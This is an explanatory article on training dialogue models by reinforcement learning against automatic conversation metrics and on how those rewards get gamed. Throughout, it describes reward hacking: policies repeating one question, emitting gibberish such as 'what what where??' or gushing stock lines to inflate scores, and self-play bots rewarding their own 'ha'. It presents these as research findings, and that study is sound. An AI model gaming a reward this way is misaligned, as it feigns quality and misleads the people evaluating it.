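# Automatic conversation metrics as rewards for dialogue models, and how they are gamed

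## Training a dialogue model against a score

A dialogue model is a program that reads a conversation and writes the next reply. Most are neural networks that learn by imitating recorded conversations. Since 2016 researchers have also trained them by reinforcement learning, in which a second program scores each of the model's replies and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The scores are automatic conversation metrics, such as how often the model repeats its own words, whether it asks a question, or how positive or toxic the text sounds. A computer can apply these metrics to millions of replies without paying human raters. But they measure only part of what people mean by a good conversation, and training hard against one can raise the score while making the conversation worse.

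Success is hardest to measure in open-domain dialogue, meaning chat without a fixed task. A flight-booking system can be judged by whether the customer gets a ticket. Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2017) point out in *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* that chat has no such obvious measure. Its designers therefore have to invent one.

### Learning by imitation

Vinyals and Le (2015), in *A Neural Conversational Model*, gave a simple recipe for imitation. The network reads the conversation so far one token at a time (a token is a word or a punctuation mark). Then, for each position in the reply, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Training adjusts the network's weights so that the tokens of the recorded reply get more probability. For a recorded reply w₁ … w_T after a conversation s, it minimises

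−Σₜ log p(wₜ | s, w₁ … wₜ₋₁).

Training a dialogue model to predict the next token is usually called maximum-likelihood training. Vinyals and Le trained the larger of their two models this way on 62 million sentences of film subtitles, treating each line as the reply to the line before it. The model could answer that a cat has a tail and no wings, but it said it was a lawyer when asked what its job was and a doctor when asked what it did. Their abstract says the model conversed well "despite optimizing the wrong objective function". People talk to exchange information over many turns, and next-token prediction does not optimize for that.

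Dull replies were the first visible problem. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a network on 20 million subtitle pairs and listed its most probable replies. "I don't know." came first for "What are you doing?", "what is your name?" and "How old are you?". On the name question, its average log-probability was −0.91, against −1.55 for "My name is Robert." This happens because names differ from film to film, so the probability of a specific answer is split among many names, while "I don't know" fits after almost anything and appears in 0.45% of the subtitle sentences. *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization* (2018) describes maximum-likelihood training as favouring replies that "average out" the replies in the data. Human text, by contrast, is more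 surprising than text from language models, in that it has a lower probability per token, according to a finding cited in the survey *Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in* (2023).

The next problem was repetition. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) had two copies of a model talk to each other. After one copy said "See you later.", the two exchanged that line until the sample ended, even though the model already included a correction against generic replies. In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) measured repetition in a general language model, not a dialogue model. When the model always picked the most probable next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. They attribute this mainly to the likelihood objective,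 because a penalty on repeated tokens reduced the repetition, but they say the network's architecture may also contribute.

Such loops are also hard to leave because the network is trained only to continue human text, but in use it has to continue its own. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) calls this exposure bias. One bad word changes the input for every later word, and the network has not been trained to recover.

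Models trained to imitate human dialogue can also reproduce its abuse. Henderson and colleagues ran an offensive-language classifier over a Twitter dialogue dataset, which flagged 3.63% of the material, and then trained two common dialogue models on that dataset. When the models chose words at random according to their probabilities, the classifier flagged 4.06% of one model's replies and 3.60% of the other's, close to the rate in the data. When a search procedure looked for the most probable reply instead, the rates fell to 0.21% and 0.48%, presumably because the most probable replies tend to be bland. The exact rates deserve little weight because the classifier was crude. On a technical-support dataset, it mislabelled talk of "killing" a computer process as hate speech. Similar abuse had already led Microsoft to take its chatbot Tay offline, after it posted racial slurs of a kind present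 in its training material.

### The conversation as a reinforcement learning problem

Dullness and repetition are properties of whole replies or conversations, but the imitation loss only measures next-token prediction. Reinforcement learning can score a whole reply or conversation. The state is the conversation so far, and the action is what the model produces next, either a single word or a complete reply. The policy is the dialogue model itself, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible reply. The reward is a number that a program computes from the text. The model is trained to maximise the sum of present and future rewards, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less. A reply that shuts down the conversation can therefore lower the total reward, even if it looks harmless by itself.

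Designers define these terms differently. Li and colleagues (2016) used only the last two turns as the state, while *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog* (Saleh, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) used all the previous turns. The choice of action matters more. If each word is an action, the policy has to choose from the whole vocabulary at every step (20,000 words in Saleh and colleagues' model), and a reward for several turns of conversation has to be credited to individual words, most of which had little to do with it. Saleh and colleagues therefore added a decision at the level of the whole reply. The other speaker can be a copy of the model, which is called self-play, or the training can use a fixed set of recorded conversations, which is called offline reinforcement learning.

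A common way to train the policy is a policy-gradient method, and the basic version is REINFORCE, which the computer scientist Ronald Williams published in 1992. The model writes a reply by drawing words from its own probabilities. The scoring program returns a number. Training compares this number with a baseline, roughly the reward that is usual in that situation. If the reply beat the baseline, the update shifts the weights so that the words of the reply become more probable in that context; if the reply fell short, they become less probable. A bigger gap gives a bigger shift. As a formula, the change in the weights is proportional to

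(reward − baseline) × gradient of log π(reply | conversation),

where π is the policy. As Ranzato and colleagues observe, this is almost the update for imitation, with the model's own word in the place of the recorded one and the score deciding how strongly to copy it, or whether to push away from it.

The method needs no derivative of the score. If a score counts question marks, for example, a tiny change in one weight usually leaves the model's most probable reply unchanged, so the count stays the same until it suddenly jumps. Ordinary gradient training can't learn from a score that changes this way. But the average score over all the replies the policy might give changes smoothly, because it is the sum of π(reply) × score(reply), and the weights appear only in π, which is smooth. The score is just a multiplier, so the update is the same whether the score comes from a word list, a second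 neural network or a person pressing a button. This is also why the policy has to be probabilistic. As Li and colleagues note, a policy with one fixed reply per conversation would bring the jumps back.

The update is noisy because it rests on a small sample of replies, often just one. The baseline exists largely to reduce this noise. There are also too many possible replies to search by chance. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10⁴⁰ strings of ten words, and a network that starts from random weights will almost never produce one that deserves a reward. Ranzato and colleagues could not get plain REINFORCE to converge in a reasonable time, so they started from a network that had already learned by imitation. Li and colleagues and Saleh and colleagues did the same for their dialogue systems. This starting network is the base model. Training can only reinforce replies that the network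 produces, so at the outset the base model determines which replies can be reinforced.

### When the score is a stand-in

A policy-gradient update raises whatever score the designer supplies, but another score that seems to measure the same thing can fall. Ranzato and colleagues trained a model to write headlines and scored it with ROUGE and BLEU, which both count overlaps with a headline written by a person. Reinforcement learning on ROUGE raised the model's ROUGE score from 13.01 to 16.22 but lowered its BLEU score from 8.16 to 5.80. Human judgements can also fail to improve with the score. Two surveys, *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) and *Neural Language Generation* (2020), cite a translation system whose BLEU gains from reinforcement learning did not show when people judged the output.

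A proxy reward is a computable score that training maximises in place of the quality people want. Reward hacking means earning a high proxy reward through behaviour the designers did not want. Saleh and colleagues saw this when a policy rewarded for asking questions settled on one question and repeated it. Over-optimisation means continuing to train after increases in the proxy reward have stopped improving quality. The true objective will "get better, then get worse", a phrase Lambert quotes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Lambert is writing about learned reward models, which are networks that predict human preferences, but the definition fits a count of question marks equally well. Over-optimisation differs from overfitting, where the training data are too narrow, because more conversations would not fix it if the score still rewarded the wrong behaviour.

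In 2017, before most of the dialogue experiments with such rewards, Henderson and colleagues warned that a badly specified reward could be catastrophic, especially in a system that learns live from its users.

One common brake is the KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's reply probabilities away from those of the base model. The letters stand for Kullback and Leibler, whose divergence measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another. To compute it, draw replies from the policy and average the logarithm of (policy probability ÷ base probability). The result is zero if the two models agree everywhere, and it is large if the policy often gives replies that the base model almost never gives. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, maximise

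average reward ÷ b − KL divergence from the base model,

with b as the strength of the penalty (they write c). A large b shrinks the reward's influence and keeps the policy near its starting point. The penalty does two jobs at once. It pays the policy for text that the base model finds plausible, and it pays for keeping several replies in play, which works against a collapse into a few stock lines.

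For a single reply, with no later turns to consider, the best policy under this objective gives each reply its base probability multiplied by exp(reward/b), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

### An invented example with three replies

This invented example is small enough to compute by hand. A user has mentioned playing music. The base model can give only three replies, and human raters would rate the quality of each from 1 to 5. The proxy reward counts question words, on the theory that good conversation partners ask questions.

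| Reply | Base probability | Quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I like jazz." | 0.55 | 3 | 0 |
| "What do you play?" | 0.44 | 5 | 1 |
| "what what where??" | 0.01 | 1 | 3 |

Before training, reward and quality have a correlation of about +0.73 across the base model's replies, which most people would take as good support for a metric. Here is what the best policy does as the penalty weakens.

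| Penalty strength b | "I like jazz." | "What do you play?" | "what what where??" | Mean reward | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 3.86 |
| 1.5 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 4.06 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 4.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 1.96 | 2.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 2.89 | 1.22 |

With a strong penalty, training on the reward improves the model's replies. Probability moves from the remark about jazz to the sensible question, and mean quality rises from 3.86 to 4.06. As the penalty weakens, the mean reward keeps rising all the way down the table, but quality falls to 4.02 at b = 1 and 1.22 at b = 0.3. At b = 0.3 the policy answers with gibberish 94% of the time, and its quality is far below that of the untrained model.

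At b = 0.3, the exponential multiplies the weight of the sensible question by about 28 and the weight of the gibberish by about 22,000, which more than cancels the sensible question's initial advantage of 44 to 1. The gibberish overtakes the sensible question once b drops below roughly 0.53. The KL penalty therefore protects against rare, high-scoring nonsense only up to a point, which depends on how rare the nonsense is and how inflated its reward is. A designer usually doesn't know either figure in advance.

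The base model's correlation of +0.73 was accurate, but it did not predict these results. In this family of policies, as the penalty weakens, mean quality changes with 1/b at a rate exactly equal to the covariance of reward and quality under the current policy. The base model's correlation therefore gives only the direction of the first small step. After that, the policy produces different replies, so the correlation has to be measured again. It falls to zero near b = 1.3, where quality peaks, and reaches −0.98 by b = 0.3.

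A correlation measured before training thus describes the replies the base model already gives, and does not show what training will do. Collecting ratings more carefully would not necessarily have helped, because a sample of 100 replies from this base model has a 37% chance of missing the gibberish entirely, and reward and quality agree perfectly across the other two replies.

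## Which countable features people like in a conversation (2016–2019)

The first scores researchers borrowed for chat were BLEU, from machine translation, and ROUGE, from summarisation. In chat, both measure how much a model's reply overlaps in wording with the recorded human reply. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) compared such scores with human judgements and found little agreement.

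Good replies to a remark often resemble each other less than good translations of a sentence do. In one of the paper's examples, a speaker suggests going to see a movie, and the recorded reply declines and suggests something active. A model's reply, "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!", is just as sensible, but its BLEU score is 0 because it shares no words with the recorded reply.

To compare automatic scores with human judgment, Liu and colleagues asked 25 volunteers to rate from 1 to 5 how well replies suited the conversation. The volunteers rated 100 replies from Twitter and 100 from technical-support chats. On Twitter, the best overlap score was a version of BLEU that counts single words and word pairs. Its rank correlation with the ratings was 0.36, compared with 0.12 for ROUGE. On technical support, no score had a statistically significant correlation with the ratings. Noisy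 ratings can't explain these low figures, because the ratings from two random halves of the volunteers had a rank correlation of about 0.95.

The modest correlation on Twitter partly reflects features that have little to do with meaning. It fell from 0.36 to 0.20 when Liu and colleagues removed punctuation and common function words. They also tried scores that compare word meanings, using vectors in which related words lie close together, but these did no better. On one of them, "i'm just so happy for you!!!!!!!" scored high as a reply to someone who had never felt sadder, probably because "happy" lies close to "welcome", a word in the recorded reply. Yet the same vector scores separated advanced models from simple ones with narrow margins of error. A score can therefore rank systems very consistently even when the ranking means little to the people who use them.

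The survey was small, and each conversation had only one recorded reply to compare against. Several recorded replies might have raised the correlations. A more basic problem with using overlap scores as rewards is that they require a recorded reply, which doesn't exist when a model chats with a new user or a copy of itself. The score then has to be computed from the conversation itself.

### Three hand-built rewards

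Li and colleagues wrote rewards of this kind for their 2016 self-play system. They wanted replies that were easy to answer, added something new and made sense in context, and they wrote a formula for each quality. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) describes the system as the first attempt to train a conversational reply generator end to end with reinforcement learning.

For ease of answering, they listed eight dull turns, such as "I have no idea", and measured how likely each would be as the next turn:

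r₁ = −(1/8) Σₛ (1/|s|) log p(s | a).

Here a is the reply that the program is scoring, s is one of the dull turns, and |s| is its length in tokens. The probability p comes from a separate model trained only by imitation, so training the policy does not change the scorer. The reward is about 2.3 if the dull turns have a typical probability of 0.1 per token after the reply, and about 4.6 if that probability is 0.01. The list has only eight turns, but Li and colleagues expected a reply that makes them less likely to make similar turns less likely too, because the network represents them similarly.

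The information-flow reward compares a speaker's latest turn with the same speaker's previous turn:

r₂ = −log cos(h₁, h₂),

where h₁ and h₂ are the vectors that the network computes for the two turns and cos measures how closely they point in the same direction. Saying the same thing twice gives a cosine of 1 and a reward of 0. As printed, the formula grows without limit as the cosine approaches zero, so a sufficiently unrelated turn could in principle outweigh everything else. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* gives a version that first passes the cosine through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. That version keeps the reward between 0.31 and 1.31.

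The last formula rewards coherence:

r₃ = (1/|a|) log p(a | the last two turns) + (1/|q|) log p_back(q | a).

The first term is high when an imitation-trained model finds the reply plausible in context. The second runs the prediction backwards and asks how well one could guess the other speaker's turn q from the reply. A generic reply such as "I don't know" does badly on the second term. The total reward is

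0.25 r₁ + 0.25 r₂ + 0.5 r₃.

Coherence gets half the weight because Li and colleagues added it to prevent replies that score well on the other two rewards but are ungrammatical or incoherent. Like a KL penalty, it favours text to which an imitation-trained model assigns high probability, but it doesn't encourage the dialogue model to keep several replies probable.

Li and colleagues tested the three rewards together, so their results can't show what each contributed. *Learning as Conversation* (2022) tested rewards separately for a bot that teaches its partner about a subject. Rewarding the bot only for covering the material made its conversations so incoherent that it did worse than a baseline model. Rewarding it only for coherence made its conversations less informative.

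Li and colleagues had people compare their trained model with the model it started from. Three judges looked at each of 500 single replies and 200 simulated conversations.

| What the judges compared | Trained model won | Trained model lost | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of a single reply | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| How easy a single reply is to answer | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Quality of a five-turn conversation | 72% | 12% | 16% |

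Whole conversations improved a great deal but single replies barely did, which is consistent with a reward designed around what happens next in the conversation. However, the judges only read transcripts of two copies of the model talking to each other. The 72% therefore measures how good the model's self-play looks to readers, which may differ from how well it converses with a person.

The automatic results are weaker evidence. Simulated conversations lasted 4.48 turns on average after training, up from 3.40. However, the program ended a conversation when a speaker used one of eight dull phrases, or when two consecutive turns by the same speaker shared more than 80% of their words. These rules closely match r₁ and r₂, so conversation length did not measure quality independently of the reward. The BLEU score fell from 1.44 to 1.28, which matters little because BLEU tracks human opinion poorly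 in chat.

Training also produced a new kind of loop, in which two copies of the model asked each other's name and age, answered "Daniel" and "Twelve", and then started again with the roles swapped. The information-flow reward did not penalise this, because each speaker's turn differed from that speaker's previous one. Li and colleagues attributed the loop to how little of the conversation their system takes into account. They also noticed that the trained model tended to end its turns with a question, as in "I'm 16, why are you asking?" Asking a question is an easy way to make "I have no idea" a less likely next turn, but they did not test whether r₁ caused the habit. They concluded that no hand-written reward could cover everything that matters in a conversation, and that rewards would ideally come from people.

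### Turning one feature up or down

Li and colleagues chose their features based on linguistic theory and the failures they had seen. *What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) measured how people's reactions changed as a feature changed. More than 100 crowdworkers chatted with each of 28 settings of a dialogue model for six turns. The task was PersonaChat, in which each side receives a short invented character and the two get to know each other. Afterwards, they rated eight aspects of the conversation, most of them from 1 to 4. Ratings that a person gives after chatting with a model are called interactive human ratings. The ratings below are corrected for strict and lenient raters, and each has an uncertainty of about ±0.1.

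See and colleagues changed the features in two ways, both without reinforcement learning. One was conditional training, in which they labelled every reply in the training data with the value of a feature and gave the model the label as an extra input. At test time they picked the label they wanted. Question-asking had eleven labels, from 0 to 10. For example, 70% of the replies with label 7 contained a question mark.

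Weighted decoding leaves the trained model alone and changes how it picks words. At each step, the program adds

weight × feature value

to the log-probability of every candidate word, and then searches for the reply with the highest total. Over a whole reply, this amounts to looking for a high value of

base probability × exp(weight × total feature value).

That is the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with the weight in place of 1/b. Raising the weight therefore lets us preview, with little compute, the replies that reinforcement learning on the same feature would favour as the penalty weakens. The preview is approximate because the search returns one high-scoring reply, while a policy would sample from many.

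#### Repetition

Repetition was the most damaging problem. In the uncontrolled model, 46.9% of word pairs had already appeared in its own earlier turns, compared with 4.7% in the human data. The table shows the results as See and colleagues increased the penalty on repeated pairs. In the last row, the two rates come from the PersonaChat data and the rating from crowdworkers who chatted with each other.

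| Weight on repeated word pairs | Repeated pairs | Replies with a question | Engagement rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.9% | 80.9% | 2.29 |
| −0.5 | 19.7% | 73.0% | 2.54 |
| −1.25 | 4.6% | 61.2% | 2.82 |
| −3.5 | 0.8% | 48.9% | 2.93 |
| −∞ (a complete block) | 0% | 46.0% | 2.87 |
| People | 4.7% | 28.8% | 3.04 |

Most of the gain came from reducing repetition to the human level. Below that level, the ratings are too close to tell apart. See and colleagues then also blocked repeated content words and used the resulting model as the starting point for most of their later tests. This model scored higher than the uncontrolled one on all eight aspects. For example, the rating for listening rose from 2.47 to 3.10, and the rating for making sense from 3.35 to 3.58.

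The question column shows that the penalty also cut the share of replies with a question from 80.9% to 46.0%, although it does not target questions. This drop is unlikely to explain much of why people liked the penalized model, because two later settings that controlled repetition had almost the same engagement rating, even though one asked questions in 80% of replies and the other in 49%.

Other evaluations found a weaker link with repetition. *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (2019), a report on a chatbot competition that used the PersonaChat task, found no clear relationship between its measures of repetition and the bots' human scores. But those bots differed in many ways, whereas See and colleagues changed one setting of one model. The competition's conversations could also be too short for repetition to show. *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain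 Dialogue Systems* (2022) notes that the competition's crowdworkers tended to produce very short ones. See and colleagues fixed the length at six turns partly for this reason. *Topic-based Evaluation for Conversational Bots* (2018) points out that a typical user rates only a few random bots and may not notice when one repeats itself. A low correlation between repetition and ratings is therefore weak evidence that people don't mind repetition.

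#### Questions

Less repetition was better over almost the whole range that See and colleagues tested. Questions had a peak.

| Label chosen | Replies with a question | Engagement rating | Listening rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.84 | 3.10 |
| 1 | 17.3% | 2.88 | 3.14 |
| 4 | 48.9% | 2.88 | 3.24 |
| 7 | 65.7% | 2.99 | 3.11 |
| 10 | 79.7% | 2.87 | 2.94 |
| 10, with a relaxed repetition block | 99.5% | 2.74 | 3.00 |

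Crowdworkers found the model most engaging when 65.7% of its replies contained a question, more than twice the 28.8% in the human data. They rated it the best listener when 48.9% did. So the right amount of questioning depends on which quality the designer wants, and copying the human rate would have produced too few questions for either.

The exact position of the engagement peak is uncertain, because its rating of 2.99 is only about 0.1 above its neighbours, which is no more than the uncertainty of each rating. The fall to 2.74 when nearly every reply contains a question is clearer. Even then, only 11.9% of the crowdworkers said that the model asked too much about them, so direct complaints would have been a poor warning sign. See and colleagues also caution that PersonaChat tells people to get to know each other, so constant questions might be less welcome in ordinary conversation. In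 the ConvAI2 competition, one leading bot did much better than its rival on the automatic scores but lost to it in the human evaluation. *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* reports a common complaint that the losing bot "asked too many questions".

The 79.7% in the table was supposed to be 100%. On its own, the label for constant questions produced a question in 97.7% of replies, but the penalty on repeated word pairs lowered that rate. Many questions begin with the same few pairs, such as "do you" and "what is", and once the model had used a pair, the penalty made the model less likely to use it again in the conversation. See and colleagues then removed the penalty from the word-by-word search and used it only to choose among finished candidates. This raised the question rate to 99.5%, but also raised the share of repeated pairs from 1.3% to 7.6%. A designer who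 adds two such scores together as a reward can't assume that each will have the effect it has alone.

To get more questions through weighted decoding, See and colleagues raised the probability of the question mark and of words on a list such as "what", "who" and "how". At a high weight, this could produce "What???????" or "Who? When? How?" A negative weight discouraged harmless statements such as "I'm learning how to knit", because they contain a listed word. Conditional training avoided these problems because the model had learned each label from real replies, in which question marks come at the end of questions. They therefore used only conditional training when they tested the question settings with people.

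#### Rare words and relatedness

To make replies more specific, See and colleagues rewarded rare words. With weighted decoding, a weight of 4 brought the average rareness up to the human level and raised engagement from 2.82 to 2.96. At a weight of 8, the model used much rarer words than people do. Engagement fell to 2.39, and the rating for making sense fell from 3.58 to 2.87. At a still higher weight, a sample reply to someone studying law began "Oh wow! Merna jean isa paino yi hao hui". The weight at which replies broke down varied from one conversation to the next.

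The measured effect of specificity also depended on how people were asked about it. On the 1-to-4 scale for interest, the model with a weight of 6 scored 2.93, against 2.84 for the model without specificity control, a difference within the margin of error. When other crowdworkers saw conversations from the two models side by side, they chose the more specific one as more interesting 84.1% of the time. See and colleagues suspect that people using the scale had partly been rating the chat task itself, which limits how interesting a conversation can be. The more specific model also scored lower for making sense (3.41 against 3.58), a drop that the side-by-side result alone would not have revealed.

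Rewarding relatedness did not improve ratings for listening. Ignoring what the other person has just said is bad conversation, so See and colleagues rewarded words close in meaning to the user's last turn. Before the main test, they read 100 examples and judged that a weight of 5 made the model less likely to ignore the user. However, crowdworkers rated that setting slightly lower for listening than a weight of 0 (3.13 against 3.21), and they rated a weight of 13 much lower (2.49). A high weight could turn an answer about coffee into a list of drinks. This measure of relatedness rises when a reply contains topic words, whether or not it answers the question.

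Conditional training failed to control how closely a reply related to the user's turn. The model learned simple properties of the reply itself, such as whether it contained a question mark, but hardly learned this one, which depends on both turns. Conditional training also failed to control repetition, because the human data contained too few repetitive examples. Weighted decoding needs no such examples, but a strong weight can make it produce text unlike human writing.

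The most engaging setting, with a question in 65.7% of replies, scored close to people on engagement (2.99 against 3.04) but lower on whether the partner seemed human (2.35 against 3.35). In its summary of the study, the Stanford AI Lab says that whether such control makes a chatbot better overall can depend on how one defines "better".

### Combining the features into one score

See and colleagues still needed thousands of human conversations to evaluate their settings. In *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems* (2019), Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues tried to predict human ratings from countable features. People chatted with their bots for at least three turns, then rated quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy on seven-point scales.

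From each conversation, the researchers computed three groups of features:

- Sentiment features rely on a network that reads a sentence and predicts which of 64 emojis would go with it. A weighted sum of the predictions gives a positive or negative score. Other features in the group track changes in the user's mood and count each "ha" that the user types.
- Similarity features compare the user's turn with the bot's reply. Some use word vectors, and one uses Infersent, a network that turns a whole sentence into a vector.
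- Engagement features are the number of words the user writes and whether the bot uses question words or question marks.

They then fitted a linear regression, which finds the weights that best predict the human quality rating from the features:

hybrid score = constant + Σ weight × feature.

To test the score on a bot, they fitted the weights on human conversations with all the other bots. The bot then talked to itself in 100 conversations of ten turns each, and they averaged the hybrid score over these conversations. Across bots, this average correlated above 0.7 with the human quality ratings and above 0.8 with the empathy ratings. Correlations for earlier automatic metrics stayed below 0.5.

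The result is promising, but it rests on only 12 data points, because the correlation compares average scores for 12 bots. The 565 human ratings, between 36 and 56 for each bot, were combined into those averages. With 12 points, a correlation of 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.21 to 0.91. The correlation also doesn't show whether the score can pick the better of two conversations with the same bot, or the better of two replies, as a training signal must.

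Six of the 12 bots had learned from Reddit conversations and six from film dialogue. The Reddit bots had an average quality rating of 2.68, against 2.26 for the film bots. A score that gave every Reddit bot a 1 and every film bot a 0 would have had a correlation of 0.83 with the 12 average ratings. The hybrid score may well measure more than the source of the training data, but a correlation above 0.7 over these bots doesn't show that it does.

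There is also some circularity. Ghandeharioun and colleagues trained half of the bots to reproduce, inside their own networks, the outputs of the emoji network and Infersent, and people liked these bots better on average. But the hybrid score uses the same two networks, so it may measure this kind of improvement better than others.

The correlation comes from 12 bots that learned by imitation, none of which had been trained to maximise the hybrid score. Once reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more common, such a correlation can disappear or even reverse, as the invented example with three replies showed.

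The form of the score makes this more likely. A linear regression can't represent a peak like the one See and colleagues found for questions. If the weight on questions is positive, each further question adds the same amount to the score, even when every reply already contains one. This may do little harm when scoring imitation-trained bots, if few of them ask too many questions, but training a policy on the score rewards it for asking as many as it can. The weights also don't show which features people value. Ghandeharioun and colleagues advise against reading them that way because several features overlap.

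Self-play makes the problem worse. In a chat with a person, laughter and long messages can be signs that the person is enjoying it. In self-play the bot also plays the user, so a policy could raise its laughter score by writing "ha" to itself. Ghandeharioun and colleagues found signs of a related problem in their own data, where extreme similarity between turns, or simply asking questions, could make self-play replies less diverse, even though the same features are useful in conversations with people.

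They argue that a combined score should be harder to exploit because its parts conflict with each other, at least in realistic conversations. They did not test this by training a bot to maximise the score, and they present the self-play version as a way to evaluate finished bots. For anyone who wants to optimise the score, they suggest having the policy talk to a different bot or to a fixed copy of itself, or adding a second network that learns to tell real conversations from generated ones. Several of the same researchers were already using individual parts of the score as rewards that year, in the work of Jaques and colleagues.

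## How the conversation metrics were turned into rewards

The MIT Media Lab researchers who developed the hybrid score also used its features as rewards in three papers, each with slightly different rules. Jaques and colleagues trained dialogue models on recorded human chats in 2019, and Saleh and colleagues trained theirs by self-play. *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020) returned to recorded chats, with more data and revised rewards. The exact wording of each rule matters because training reinforces any reply that satisfies it, sensible or not.

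### Sentiment

The sentiment rewards rely on DeepMoji, a network that predicts which of 64 emojis would go with a sentence. Felbo, Mislove and colleagues (2017), in *Using millions of emoji occurrences to learn any-domain representations*, trained it on 1,246 million English tweets that contained these emojis. The network learned to predict each writer's emoji from the words, so nobody had to label the tweets by hand. A tweet with several different emojis became one training example for each emoji. Felbo and colleagues also repeated tweets with rarer emojis until all 64 were equally common, so that the network couldn't do well by always predicting the popular ones.

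On new tweets, DeepMoji's first guess was right 17.0% of the time, against 1.6% for random guessing, and its top five guesses included the right emoji 43.8% of the time. These figures understate its ability, since several emojis may suit the same tweet. A much simpler bag-of-words classifier reached 36.2% on the top-five measure, so a lot of the signal lies in the choice of words. Felbo and colleagues caution that an emoji doesn't always match the emotion of the text, because people sometimes add a positive one to an otherwise negative message.

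For each sentence, DeepMoji outputs 64 probabilities that add up to 1. Ghandeharioun and colleagues gave every emoji a weight by hand and defined

sentiment = Σ (weight of emoji × probability of emoji),

so that a higher score means a more positive sentence. Saleh and colleagues reused these weights. According to both papers by Jaques and colleagues, the group set the weights after observing how well DeepMoji detected users' emotions in online chat.

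DeepMoji's results on standard sentiment tests don't measure how accurate the reward is. It reached 88% accuracy on one set of tweets and 93% on a set of YouTube comments after Felbo and colleagues trained it further on examples that people had labelled as positive or negative. The reward uses the hand-set weights in place of that training.

In an invented example, happy emojis have a weight of 1, unhappy ones −1 and the rest 0. For "That's great, I'm so happy!", DeepMoji might put 70% of its probability on happy emojis and 10% on unhappy ones, which gives a score of 0.6. For "I'm sorry, that must hurt", it might put 10% on happy emojis and 60% on unhappy ones, which gives −0.5. If the user has just said that their dog died, the second reply is much better. But the formula uses only the reply, so the first reply scores 0.6 after any message, and the easiest way for a dialogue model to score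 well is to repeat one gushing sentence.

The same formula can also score the user's next message, which rewards the bot for how the user responds. A bereaved user is unlikely to answer "That's great, I'm so happy!" cheerfully, so a tactless reply could lose reward. Saleh and colleagues scored the bot's messages, Jaques and colleagues scored the user's in 2019, and the 2020 rewards include both. But someone having a bad day may sound unhappy whatever the bot writes, and an unprompted compliment may earn a warm "thank you!" even if the bot has ignored everything the user said.

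Both offline papers also describe a reward for improvement in the user's mood. It depends on whether the user's most positive message came after the most negative one. If a user's messages score −0.2, −0.6, 0.1 and 0.4, the conversation passes. If they score 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, it fails, although the user was happy throughout. A bot could pass by insulting the user early and then apologising.

Another of Ghandeharioun and colleagues' measures, sentiment coherence, does take context into account. It compares the emoji probabilities for the user's message with those for the bot's reply. It would favour a sad reply to sad news, but also an angry reply to an angry user. None of the three papers included it in its final combined reward.

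### Questions

In both offline papers, a reply earns 0.5 if it contains "how", "what", "where", "why", "when" or "who", and another 0.5 if it contains a question mark. Saleh and colleagues gave a reward only when a reply contained both a question word and a question mark.

| Reply | Offline rule | Self-play rule |
|---|---|---|
| "What do you play?" | 1 | full reward |
| "Do you like jazz?" | 0.5 | 0 |
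| "I'm learning how to knit." | 0.5 | 0 |
| "how how??" | 1 | full reward |
| "That sounds hard." | 0 | 0 |

The offline rule gives the same reward to a statement about knitting as to a real question about jazz. The self-play rule stops rewarding the statement, but it gives nothing for yes-or-no questions, which the offline rule already under-rewarded. This encourages a policy to ask only questions that begin with a word on the list. Neither rule checks grammar, so "how how??" gets the full reward under both, as does the one-word reply "What?"

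The reward for each reply is capped. A second question word or a third question mark adds nothing, whereas in the earlier example with three replies, each question word raised the score. Because the cap applies to each reply separately, a policy earns the most by putting a question in every reply, but See and colleagues' crowdworkers were most engaged when about two-thirds of replies contained one. The reward also doesn't depend on earlier turns, so "Where do you live?" earns the full amount even if the user has just answered it.

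### Repetition

The 2019 rewards did not penalize repetition. The other two papers penalize it by counting reused words and making the count negative. The 2020 paper has two counts, one for words repeated within a reply and one for words repeated across the conversation. Saleh and colleagues count the words in a reply that the bot had already used in earlier turns.

Suppose the bot has said "I play guitar in a band" and the user mentions being in one too. If the penalty is 1 point per reused word and the bot now asks "What songs does your band play?", it loses 2 points for reusing "band" and "play". The question is natural, and it reuses those words because it stays on the subject. A nonsense reply like "Tuesday forks admire soup" would lose nothing, because the bot hasn't used any of those words before. Short replies also tend to lose fewer points than long ones, since the penalty is a count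 and not a percentage.

The counts leave out stop words, very common words such as "the" and "is" that nobody can talk for long without reusing. Saleh and colleagues also left out question words, without giving a reason. This exemption eases the conflict See and colleagues had found between penalizing repetition and asking questions.

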